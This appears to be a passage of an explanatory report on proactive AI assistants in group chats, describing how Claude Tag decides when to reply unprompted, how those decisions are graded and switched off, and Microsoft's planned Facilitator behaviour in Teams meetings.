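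An earlier version of Claude Tag used a small classifier that decided from each message alone whether Claude should act. Anthropic's *Claude Tag now reads even more of the room* (2026) illustrates the weakness of this approach with two engineers working on the same bug. One has a theory and the other has the evidence for it, but neither engineer asks for anything, so the classifier does nothing both times. Since August 2026, Claude has made the decision itself, using recent messages from the whole channel. In the example, it notices the connection and starts to investigate. Under the stricter rule on the current help page, Claude can do such longer work on an untagged message only if someone in the channel has told it to pick up that kind of task.

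Anthropic grades Claude's decisions about when to respond on criteria such as how useful a comment is, how confident Claude is in it, and whether a person would be better placed to answer. It reports that these decisions improved by roughly 30%, but gives no separate figures for needless replies and missed ones, so readers can't tell whether Claude improved by speaking more or less.

The assistant also records whether people act on its unprompted replies, and replies less often in channels where people ignore them. This comes closer to learning how much each group minds unprompted replies than anything in ProACT or GroupGPT. Like any measure based on engagement, it can mislead, because people may ignore a correct warning.

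Unless an administrator has locked the setting, any member of a channel can make Claude wait for a mention, and the change applies to everyone. So one person can turn off all unprompted help, including help that only others would have seen. Claude also stops reading a channel after ten days in which nobody mentions it and it posts nothing, or when people have posted enough messages since its last one. It doesn't tell members when it stops, so those who rely on it to catch mistakes could take its silence to mean there are none.

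Microsoft plans a narrower kind of initiative for Facilitator, an assistant that someone has to add to a Teams meeting. Microsoft says Facilitator already posts reminders halfway through and near the end. From February 2027, Microsoft (2026) expects it to search the web when nobody responds to a factual question and post the answer in the meeting's chat, typically less than once per meeting. As in the trivia game, people get the first chance to answer. Microsoft doesn't specify how long Facilitator will wait, which Bohus and Horvitz's method was designed to determine.
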